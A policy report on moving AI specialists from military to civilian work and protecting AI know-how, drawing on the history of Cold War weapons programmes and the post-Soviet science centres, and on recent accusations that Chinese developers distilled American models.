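# Moving AI specialists from military to civilian work, and protecting sensitive AI know-how

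## What AI know-how is and who holds it

Governments and companies that want to limit the spread of dangerous technical knowledge must consider the people who have it. Broadly, they can give these specialists good civilian jobs, so that fewer of them work for weapons programmes, or they can restrict what specialists see, take with them and do after they leave. States tried both with weapons scientists during and after the Cold War. The same problem arises with AI because much of the knowledge behind the most capable systems is in the heads of people at private companies, and armed forces want those systems too.

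Four terms recur in this report. Redirection means paying people with weapons expertise to do civilian work, or placing them in civilian jobs, as science centres in the former Soviet states did after 1991. Leakage is the spread of knowledge, through theft or careless talk, to people its owner did not intend to have it. Retention means keeping specialists in their current company, laboratory or country. Vetting means that an employer or a state checks someone's background and conduct, both before they get access to sensitive work and while they have it.

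The British atomic bomb project is an early case of specialists leaving a secret programme with little more than their memories. During the Second World War, a British mission of more than twenty scientists worked at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The United States ended the collaboration in 1946, and the British left their written records behind. At home they helped to compile a working manual from memory, hoping to copy the Nagasaki bomb without repeating the American research. They could list the components and explain the principle, but they knew little about working plutonium, and none of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold the molten metal. According to *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), the intended copy took five years, longer than the original, and the team changed the design twice. The case is an imperfect test of how much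 specialists can reproduce from memory, because one member, Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union, had taken papers out of Los Alamos, and the project was also short of staff and of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes.

### The forms that AI know-how takes

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model. Code means the programs that prepare data, train the model and run it. Data are the text, images and other records from which the model learns. An algorithmic insight is a technique or design idea that improves AI systems or makes them cheaper to build or run. Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire by doing and cannot fully write down. How much one departing employee could take differs a good deal between these forms.

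| Form | Can someone copy it? | Can someone memorise it? | Can someone teach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, as a file | No, there are far too many numbers | No |
| Code | Yes, as files | Short pieces, and the logic of longer ones | The logic, to another programmer |
| Data | Yes, though the files may be very large | No | Only the methods of collecting and cleaning them |
| Algorithmic insights | Yes, where someone has written them down | Often | Often, sometimes in a few sentences |
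| Tacit knowledge | No | The holder already carries it, often without noticing | Slowly, by working side by side |

Insights are the hardest kind of AI know-how to write security rules for. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the American research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), sorts them by the stage at which they apply. Some, such as the transformer, the design used in today's large language models, improve a model before or during its main training. Others, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, apply after the main training. In that method, people's judgements of a model's answers guide further training. A third group makes a finished model cheaper to run or improves its answers.

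An insight can be as small as a new way of wording a prompt or as large as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. Small insights can be just as valuable as large ones, and they are harder to protect because one person can remember them. Experts consulted by RAND thought that an idea as important as the mechanism inside the transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. An insight may also exist in several places. For example, a training recipe can be in code, internal documents and its developers' memories, so a thief can steal the files or get a developer to talk.

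A thief can use stolen weights straight away. A stolen insight doesn't come with a working model, but its new owner can apply it to one generation of models after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore judge some insights more valuable strategically than any single model, provided the recipient has enough computing power, data and engineering talent to use them. A recipient without those resources might use the insight to close one particular gap, or sell it to someone better equipped.

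### Tacit knowledge in weapons programmes

The engineering talent in that condition is partly tacit: people have skills they can't fully explain, just as most people can ride a bicycle but can't explain how. The fullest evidence on how much this matters comes from the history of weapons programmes. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that nuclear weapons design depends on this kind of skill. It concludes that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, anyone who wanted the bomb again would have to do something like reinvent it.

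Part of the evidence in the study, which MacKenzie's book reprints, comes from the founding of Los Alamos. Physicists already understood the principle of the bomb by early 1943. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would become the laboratory's director, wrote that three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first staffing plan provided for 43 people, including secretaries, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of that growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but much of it came from practical engineering that the physicists had taken for granted, such as building a gun that was fast enough and still fitted inside an aircraft.

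MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even the best computer simulations only approximate a real explosion, and that the judgement needed to fill the gap comes from years of working with experienced colleagues and watching tests. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of the research, puts the number of fully experienced American designers at no more than a few dozen. The designers had a reason to overstate the importance of their judgement, because the need for it was an argument against a ban on nuclear testing. MacKenzie concedes this, but adds that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit skill.

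The Soviet Union took four years to copy the American plutonium bomb, slightly longer than the original had taken, even though Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description and diagram in June 1945. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, asked for 70 people and needed many times that number. He said afterwards that the stolen information had not much reduced the experimental work. American officials have claimed that China later gave Pakistan a complete, tested design, and that Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master it.

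The dates in these cases are weaker evidence than they seem that documents alone did not transfer the capability. The Soviet Union spent much of its four years building an industry to produce plutonium, and nobody knows how long the design work would have taken if it had already had the material. Only Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, could draw on an existing stock of fissile material. It also had access to Los Alamos's data, and its first two tests, in 1953, failed. But Livermore had chosen to try a different kind of core, so the failures do not show whether it could have copied a working bomb from the files.

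The specific problems are more persuasive. The copying teams repeatedly got stuck on matters such as casting explosives evenly, which a diagram could not solve, though they solved them eventually. The Soviet Union, France and China all appear to have built bombs without extensive personal contact with an earlier successful team. A lack of experienced people made these programmes slow and expensive but did not stop them. The British were slow even with experienced people, partly because each veteran had seen only some of the work.

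Biological weapons are a similar case. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, interviewed former weapons scientists from the American and Soviet programmes. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says that the first recruits to Vector, a Soviet facility founded in the 1970s, included leading virologists who had never worked on weapons. They needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with weapons scientists from another site to train them. American veterans, whose programme had started without such teachers, told her that they had needed about two decades. She adds that skill with anthrax is of little help with plague.

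Part of the reason is that scientists usually adapt a standard procedure to their own equipment and seldom record the changes, so the documents that reach another laboratory are incomplete. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a scholarly discussion of Ouagrham-Gormley's book, addresses this problem. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, found that a programme's success depends on how its managers organise the work as well as on having skilled people, and that secrecy hampers a covert programme by restricting the flow of knowledge among its own staff. NCEEER's *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former Soviet production plant in Kazakhstan, likewise concluded that money, recipes and equipment are not enough to produce a usable weapon without the accumulated experience of people who have made one.

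All this relies on the recollections of veterans, who may be inclined to see their work as difficult. But several of Ouagrham-Gormley's interviewees first told her that terrorists could easily produce a weapon, and changed their minds only when she took them through the process stage by stage. This makes it less likely that they were simply flattering themselves, although her questions may have nudged them towards her view.

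### Why AI may be easier to pass on

AI researchers share code and papers, and much of this material is easier to reuse than a bomb diagram. A copied program behaves much the same on any suitable computer, whereas a microbe's behavior can change between laboratories with the humidity or the acidity of the water. The comparison to weapons hardly applies to model weights, because someone who buys a stolen file has the finished product and doesn't need to learn how it was made.

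The boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge also shifts as people write software to do work that once required trained skill, and manufacturers sell equipment that earlier programmes had to build themselves. Eden and colleagues leave open whether the argument about tacit knowledge in biology will survive new gene-editing tools. Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 is a reason for caution about how far equipment can replace skill. It bought computers, furnaces and specialised presses abroad but still had no bomb by the time of the Gulf War. MacKenzie attributes this partly to a shortage of skilled staff, though an Israeli air raid had also disabled the reactor that the programme may have been counting on for plutonium.

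Weapons history is probably a poor guide to what happens after someone steals a finished AI model, but a better guide to whether a rival can train the next one, because that still takes people who can tell why a large training run is going wrong. It is hard to say how much better, because RAND's judgements rest on a literature scan and consultations with 20 experts, and nobody in that exercise watched a team try to rebuild a competitor's system from its documents.

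### Who does military AI work

People with these skills work for several kinds of employer. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 military systems with publicly documented AI or unmanned capabilities, using information from 2019 to 2024. For five of them, the only developer named is an armed force or a government agency. These five include Project Maven, which the list credits to the US Defense Department and its mapping-intelligence agency, and Lavender, which the Israeli military developed.

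Companies account for nearly all the rest. Established contractors such as Boeing and Northrop Grumman build aircraft and vessels, as do China's state-owned aviation and shipbuilding groups. Younger firms such as Palantir and Shield AI sell software for command, targeting or the control of drone swarms. Smaller countries have their own suppliers, such as the Estonian firm Milrem, whose ground robot has been used in Ukraine. The list counts systems, so it doesn't show how many specialists each employer has. It also omits systems that governments keep secret, so it probably understates the work of state laboratories.

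Commercial AI companies become involved in military work differently. They build general-purpose models and license them to armed forces as well as other customers, an arrangement the Pentagon extended in its 2026 agreements. Scale AI's Defense Llama, which appears in the list, is adapted from Meta's general-purpose Llama model. An engineer can therefore contribute to military work without ever joining a military project.

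Universities supply both research and people. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that military programmes recruit civilian researchers, often without clear disclosure or a way to opt out, and that university laboratories may come under secrecy rules as a result. They are arguing for regulation and do not count the researchers affected, so the scale remains unclear. They also report that armed forces in many countries worry about having too little AI expertise of their own, which helps explain their interest in civilian researchers.

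Specialists can move among these employers because AI is unusually dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves civilian and military purposes. To build a model that recognises vehicles from the air, a team collects images, labels them, trains a neural network and tests it on images not used in training, whether the customer manages traffic or selects targets. Civilian and military models also share many faults. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that learned from forest scenes and then misidentifies vehicles in a desert, and civilian models have the same weakness when conditions differ from their training data. General language models make civilian and military work even more alike, because the same model can summarise company reports or intelligence reports.

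Newcomers to military work have to learn its particular requirements, such as handling classified data and testing under combat conditions, but nothing in the overlap with civilian work suggests a conversion period like the five years at Vector. An AI specialist redirected to a civilian job will usually go on using most of the skills that a military employer wanted. Civilian work also preserved some weapons skills in the nuclear field, since reactor designers and bomb designers both study how neutrons behave, but much of a bomb designer's craft fades without practice.

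## How AI know-how spreads and how long it stays valuable

Specialists take knowledge with them when they change jobs, but AI know-how also reaches other developers in other ways. This limits what governments and companies can achieve by managing people. It can also make one person's departure matter less, because a competitor may soon get the same knowledge another way.

### Routes to another developer

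Know-how can reach another developer by seven main routes, and only one of them requires a specialist to move.

| Route | What the recipient gets | Does a specialist have to move? |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Insights, and sometimes code | No |
| Open-weight release, where a developer lets anyone download a model's weights | A finished model and much of its design | No |
| Job moves | Insights and tacit knowledge | Yes |
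| Conversation | Small insights | No, but someone has to talk |
| Theft | Weights, code or documents | No, though an insider can make it easier |
| Independent rediscovery | An insight that the recipient works out alone | No |
| Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs | Some of the other model's abilities | No |

Publication and open-weight release help rich and poor developers alike. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with far less computing power than its American competitors, has published methods that those competitors can also use. Developers also change their minds about openness. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the Chinese company Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models partly because of DeepSeek's example, while Alibaba releases most of its models but keeps the best ones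 closed. A company that restricts its own staff has no influence over what other developers release.

Tacit knowledge spreads mainly when researchers change jobs. Some have left OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, for smaller developers such as Mistral in France, while others leave universities and small companies for the richest ones. Knowledge also spreads through conversation, which is harder to observe and which computer security alone will not stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that even a glimpse of a screen can give away some insights.

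Independent rediscovery can be quick once a developer has announced that something works. In late 2020 Google DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins far better than earlier methods. A small academic team knew the outline of the design but not its details or the training method. Within seven months the team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, and published it on the same day as DeepMind's full description. RoseTTAFold was clearly less accurate, scoring about 80% on a standard measure against 90% for AlphaFold 2, but Epoch AI estimates that it took about half the computing power to train.

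Something similar happened after OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Several other developers had reasoning models within months, and Epoch AI repeats a rumour that one of them, Anthropic, needed only about two weeks to reproduce the method. This case is weaker evidence of rediscovery than RoseTTAFold, because staff at these companies change jobs and talk to one another, and outsiders can't tell how much each team worked out alone.

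### Distillation and the accusations of 2025 and 2026

Distillation, in the strict sense, trains a weaker model on the probabilities that a stronger model assigns to every possible next word. Outsiders who pay for access usually see only the finished text, so they have to train on that. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms of service.

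Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, does not sell access to them in China. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Chinese developers get round this by buying access from resellers, who run large networks of fraudulent accounts and mix the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic bans one account, the reseller opens another, and one network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. The developer then sends thousands of variations of a prompt that targets one skill, such as programming. Some prompts ask Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which produces training material for a reasoning model. Others ask it to grade answers, which can guide the new model's reinforcement learning.

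The best-known accusations began in January 2025, after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek had improperly distilled its models. In a February 2026 memo to a US House of Representatives committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling ChatGPT's models over the previous year. DeepSeek had not commented publicly when *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reported the accusation later that month.

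Anthropic published its own accusation on 23 February 2026. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers, MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot AI (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). Anthropic said it traced the accounts through internet addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and that when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

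In a letter seen by Reuters in June 2026, Anthropic accused people connected with Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign against it so far. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, as saying that distillation is a common technique and that Anthropic was trying to hold back Chinese competitors.

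After Moonshot presented its Kimi K3 model in July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, said that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop it. He also said that Moonshot had acquired advanced Nvidia chips and used more of them in Thailand, which would suggest a way round American export controls (AFP, *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*). Moonshot had not responded publicly by the next day (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). Some specialists doubted that Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because so little time had passed between the two releases. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that some researchers complained that the government had offered no evidence,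 and that some pointed to technical innovations in K3 itself.

One piece of evidence did come from outside the government and Anthropic. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers statistically and found that it called itself Claude in a significant share of them. This suggests that K3's training data included text written by Claude, but it does not show how the text got there. People post a lot of Claude's output online, and any developer that collects web pages will pick some of it up.

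In an advisory on 8 September, several US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. The next day, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral method that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

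The figures for accounts and exchanges are probably the most reliable part of these claims, because Anthropic can count the traffic on its own service. Outsiders cannot check who was behind the accounts, because Anthropic has not published the underlying records. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter and has long supported export controls. The ministry's reply does not settle whether distillation took place, since it defends the practice as normal without denying that it happened. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the American disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

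Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens, or word fragments, from the exchanges Anthropic reported, assuming about 10,000 tokens per exchange. By comparison, DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distil R1 into a set of smaller models. Epoch AI concludes that distillation can reduce the computing power a developer needs several times over, though it acknowledges that the evidence is patchy.

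Distillation works less well as the new model gets smaller. On a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their makers had in mind and worse on others. A company can prevent others from distilling its strongest model by keeping it in-house or limiting it to selected customers, but it loses sales by doing so.

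### What a lead is worth

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing power it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Suppose that better methods reduce this amount by a factor *g* every year. Someone who obtains know-how worth *L* years of progress then needs less computing power by a factor of

saving = *g*^*L*

With a full year's worth of know-how, a developer can do with 10 million dollars of computing what would otherwise cost 30 million if *g* is 3, or 60 million if *g* is 6.

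Older estimates of *g* cluster around 3. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares several of them, including an earlier finding by Epoch AI that the necessary computing power halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put it at about 6. They first combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single capability score *C* for each model. They then assumed that the score rises with the logarithm of the computing power *F* used in training:

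*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

In this equation, *k* is the gain in capability from more computing power, and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that the same developer had trained in the same way, so the models differed mainly in computing power. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly factor is *e* to the power 0.297/0.168, or about 6.

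The range around this figure runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from *k*, because Ho and colleagues had suitable data for only three families of models, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. Two families give yearly factors of 5 and 4, close to the older estimates. The third, Llama 3.1, gives 20, and the researchers could not explain why. Tracking the models with the best methods for their time, instead of the most capable models, raised the central estimate to about 9. All these figures depend on the assumption that progress is equally fast for small and large training runs, which the researchers had too little data to test.

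| Yearly factor *g* | Saving if *L* is one year | Saving if *L* is six months | Saving if *L* is four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bottom of the range) | None | None | None |
| 3 (older estimates) | 3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 6 (December 2025 estimate) | 6 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 50 (top of the range) | 50 | 7.1 | 3.7 |

*L* depends on the recipient as well as on the know-how. A leak of a year's progress saves a factor of 6 only for a developer that would otherwise have stayed a year behind. If the developer would have reached the same point six months later anyway, at the usual pace of progress, the saving falls from 6 to 2.4, or from 3 to 1.7 with the older estimate.

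This calculation assumes that developers acquire know-how gradually. For a single idea that cannot be split up, a leak instead gives the recipient the full benefit until the day it would have found the idea alone, and none after that. If a large training run takes about three months, as Epoch AI supposes, a six-month head start leaves time for about two runs.

In practice nobody knows *L* in advance. A security officer deciding how strictly to protect an idea would have to guess when competitors will find it, and they may already have found it without telling anyone.

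### How long leads last

Open-weight models offer a rough check, because anyone can test them against earlier closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open models since January had trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had put the lag at three months.

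Leads have sometimes lasted longer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a set of programming tasks, found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek released R1, a capable open reasoning model, only four months after o1, though R1 did not fully catch up. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber skills in October 2026, and about seven months in September on a test that uses photographs of furniture assembly.

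The lag also differs from the distance to the best model available. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that the open model GLM-5.2 matched the score of a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But by then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored nine points higher on the same index.

A lag of four months suggests that a lead in capability usually lasts months and seldom years. If a lead in know-how lasted equally long, a leak would save its recipient a factor of about 1.8 at the central estimate. But the lag can't show how much know-how leaks, because open developers also do their own research, read published papers, hire people, distil other companies' models and buy more chips, all of which affect the lag. It also depends on which companies release their weights and whether closed companies have stronger unreleased models. Nobody has a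 comparison group of developers that caught up without leaks.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 shows how hard the causes are to separate. It came out in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and scored almost as high on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained it with about one-eleventh of the computing power used for GPT-5. Ordinary algorithmic progress at a factor of 6 a year would reduce the computing power needed by a factor of about 2.3 over that time, and even progress at a factor of 50 a year would reduce it by a factor of only about 6. Distillation or leaked insights could explain the rest, but so could Moonshot's own research, training aimed at the benchmarks, or a mistake in the estimates, as Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

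### What the recipient must already have

The formula gives the saving on a training run that the recipient can carry out. A developer that could afford only a hundredth of the computing power needed for a leading model could not train one even with a sixfold saving.

Computing power is very unevenly distributed. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If a developer with a tenth of a leader's computing power learns everything the leader knows, both will use the same methods, but the tenfold gap in computing power will remain. Copying can't put the smaller developer's methods ahead of the leader's, and they would have to be about 1.3 years ahead if *g* is 6, or 2.1 years ahead if *g* is 3, to make up for the gap on their own.

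Some insights, such as the transformer, also save more computing power in large training runs than in small ones, so a leader with larger runs benefits more from the same idea. A recipient still has to experiment to learn how a borrowed idea works with its own data and machines. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they still have to do most of the trial and error themselves, whatever they have learned from others. Anthropic similarly argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips.

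A lack of data can be just as limiting. A method for teaching a model to program by trial and error is little use without thousands of programming problems and an automatic way to check the solutions. Distillation can supply some of the material, but Epoch AI expects developers to also need their own practice tasks and large-scale reinforcement learning. The recipient also needs staff with the tacit knowledge to run the training.

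Open weights have relaxed some of these requirements. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. A recipient that learns such a technique can try it on an open model and skip initial training, the most expensive stage, though it still needs computing power for the later training.

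The developers best equipped to use a leaked insight are often close behind the leader and would probably have found it themselves within months. Those far behind have more to learn but usually lack the chips, data or staff to use the insight. A leak would most help a recipient that is well equipped but far behind, such as a state laboratory with plenty of chips but little experience of training large models.

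## Programmes that paid weapons scientists to do civilian research

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of weapons scientists suddenly had little or no pay. Western governments feared that a state with money and equipment but few experienced people, such as Iran, Iraq or North Korea, might hire them. The United States, the European Union and Japan responded by paying these scientists to do civilian research in their own countries. This was probably the largest attempt so far to move scientists out of weapons work, and it lasted long enough for auditors and social scientists to examine it.

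### The fear of 1991 and 1992

The Soviet Union had several hundred institutes that researched, developed and produced weapons of mass destruction, and nobody had a reliable count of their staff. Officials of the later aid programmes estimated that between 30,000 and 75,000 senior scientists worked there when the country collapsed, along with thousands of junior scientists and technicians. The estimate appears in *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

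American weapons designers were among the first outsiders to hear how bad conditions had become. They knew some of their Soviet counterparts from joint work on verifying nuclear test treaties and began exchange visits almost as soon as the Soviet Union dissolved. According to *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (Alessi and Lehman, 1998), the Americans worried that Soviet designers, testers and fabricators would leave in large numbers for states that wanted nuclear weapons. In November 1991 Congress approved $400 million to help transport, guard and destroy Soviet weapons, and plans for a science centre in Moscow grew out of the same effort.

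The hardship lasted for years. In 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the director of Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two nuclear weapons design laboratories, killed himself. His employees had gone without pay for more than five months, and he could no longer bear being unable to help them, according to PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region.

The mass departure to hostile states does not seem to have happened. According to *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000), few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. Schweitzer, the first director of the Moscow centre, knew the laboratories well, but a scientist who secretly sold a design would have tried to hide it from him.

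The science centres paid no grants until 1994, so they cannot be the reason people stayed in 1992 and 1993. State control is a more likely reason, at least for nuclear designers, most of whom lived in closed cities where the government controlled who could move and allowed very little emigration. Many people also had other ways to earn a living. At some institutes about half the staff left within two years of the Soviet collapse, but the directors told GAO that most of those who left were junior scientists, technicians and support staff.

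Low emigration is only partly reassuring. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) points out that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the spy at Los Alamos, could do damage without emigrating. A programme could therefore fail because of one scientist even if it kept thousands at home.

### How the science centres worked

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia signed the agreement for the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in November 1992. The Russian parliament, which was in conflict with President Boris Yeltsin, refused to consider it, and ISTC's board did not hold its first meeting until March 1994. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United States signed an agreement for the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine in October 1993. This agreement was identical in substance to ISTC's, according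 to NTI's *Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU)*. The centre began funding projects in 1995.

Both centres gave grants to scientists, who kept their jobs and did civilian research in their own laboratories on subjects such as cancer drugs, reactor safety and pollution. To apply, a team wrote a proposal that named its members and their weapons experience, and sent it through its institute to the national government. The government had to approve the project and certify that the senior members knew enough to be a proliferation risk. The State Department, which ran the American side of the programme, had no independent way to verify the certification.

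Because the programme needed government consent, Russia could also keep whole institutes out. Four biological weapons institutes under its Ministry of Defence never submitted a proposal, so the programme could not reach their senior scientists. Their absence mattered because Western governments did not know what Russia planned to do with the biological weapons capability it had inherited.

Once a government had approved a proposal, the centre checked the work plan and sent it to the countries that provided the money. In the United States, about 1,000 proposals a year went through three reviews. Scientists from the national laboratories and elsewhere judged the quality of the research. Officials from several departments checked that it did not conflict with American policy, for example by supporting an institute that worked with Iranian scientists in sensitive fields. They also looked for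 military uses, and rejected a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once because the same technology could launch several warheads.

The reviewers recommended against American funding for projects in which fewer than half of the scientists were senior weapons scientists, unless other countries shared the cost. Before the March 2001 meeting of ISTC's board, the State Department reviewed 148 proposals and found that 92 met its criteria, but funded only 31. It preferred teams with many senior scientists and good research plans, but a weaker proposal could win a grant if it came from an institute that particularly worried the reviewers.

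After the board approved a project, the centre and the team agreed on a detailed contract. By 1998 the average ISTC grant was about $320,000 and ran for 30 months. The centre paid tax-free wages into each scientist's bank account, so the money did not pass through the institute or a ministry. A senior scientist received $20 to $22 for each day on the project, when the average worker earned about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. The institute got up to 10% of the project's cost for overheads such as heating and electricity. Grants also covered equipment and trips to conferences abroad.

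Scientists had to fill in timesheets, and their institutes sent financial and technical reports every quarter. At least once during each project, accountants and technical specialists from the centre spent a day at the institute. They interviewed scientists in confidence, compared the timesheets with the financial reports and looked at results or prototypes. American defence auditors made another 84 checks in 1999 and 2000, and took technical experts along on 44 of them.

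These checks found that some scientists had claimed more than the 220 days a year the centres allowed, and that one in Ukraine had charged for days he spent in hospital. On two projects at a Russian institute, some scientists could not show that they had worked the time they charged for, and the State Department stopped new funding there until the institute resolved the matter. But the auditors had to announce their visits 20 to 35 days ahead, and they could see only the project's records, so they could not find out what a scientist did for the rest of the year.

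### Growth, and the loss of two founding members

By March 2001 the two centres had received $328.5 million for projects, about half of it from the United States and a third from the European Union. ISTC went on to support more than 2,750 projects with more than 90,000 participants. The Ukrainian centre has allocated over $470 million to nearly 2,400 projects, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists* (2026).

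ISTC's total includes junior colleagues and technicians as well as weapons scientists. Senior weapons scientists made up only a little more than half of the people on projects with American funding up to 2000. The total also counts someone who worked on a project for a few days the same as someone who worked on it for three years, so it doesn't measure how many weapons scientists were redirected.

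Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave ISTC, and had left by 2015. Its economy had by then recovered from the crisis of the 1990s, and its government no longer wanted to be an aid recipient. The centre moved its headquarters from Moscow to Kazakhstan and continued with its other members.

In January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the Ukrainian centre and 65 other organisations and treaties. The White House's *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) calls membership in all of them contrary to American interests and does not assess the centre's work. ISTC is not on the list. As recently as September 2025, American representatives attended the Ukrainian centre's board meeting, which approved $16.2 million in funding for the year. The European Union still funds the centre, but Euromaidan Press reports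 that Russia's invasion has displaced many Ukrainian researchers and made their future less certain, which revives the concern that the centre was set up to address.

### Industry partnerships, and the move to Iraq and Libya

Research grants supported scientists only temporarily, so the United States also tried to create permanent civilian jobs for them. In 1994 the Energy Department started Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which paired American companies with weapons institutes to develop products. A US national laboratory supervised each project, and the company shared the cost in the hope of selling the result. The Nuclear Cities Initiative, which began in 1998, tried to bring employers to Russia's closed nuclear cities. The Defense Department had its own programmes for converting weapons factories.

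These programmes could report contact with tens of thousands of experts, but Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, estimates in the Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise* that they created a few thousand jobs at most. She attributes much of the shortfall to bureaucratic habits. The Defense Department chose American partners by lowest bid, as it usually did, so some had never worked in Russia or converted a factory. Many of these partners made simple consumer goods, which one scientist compared to asking Los Alamos to make nappies. The Russians had expected advanced technology.

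Jobs were slow to create and hard to count, so managers at the Energy Department and the science centres turned to counting the scientists who had taken part in any project, a figure they could report every year. Weiner argues that this changed whom they paid. The scientists with most reason to sell their knowledge were older, had lost their standing and lacked skills in demand in the new economy. Younger scientists were easier to recruit for short research projects, but many of them expected to stay in Russia's weapons complex anyway.

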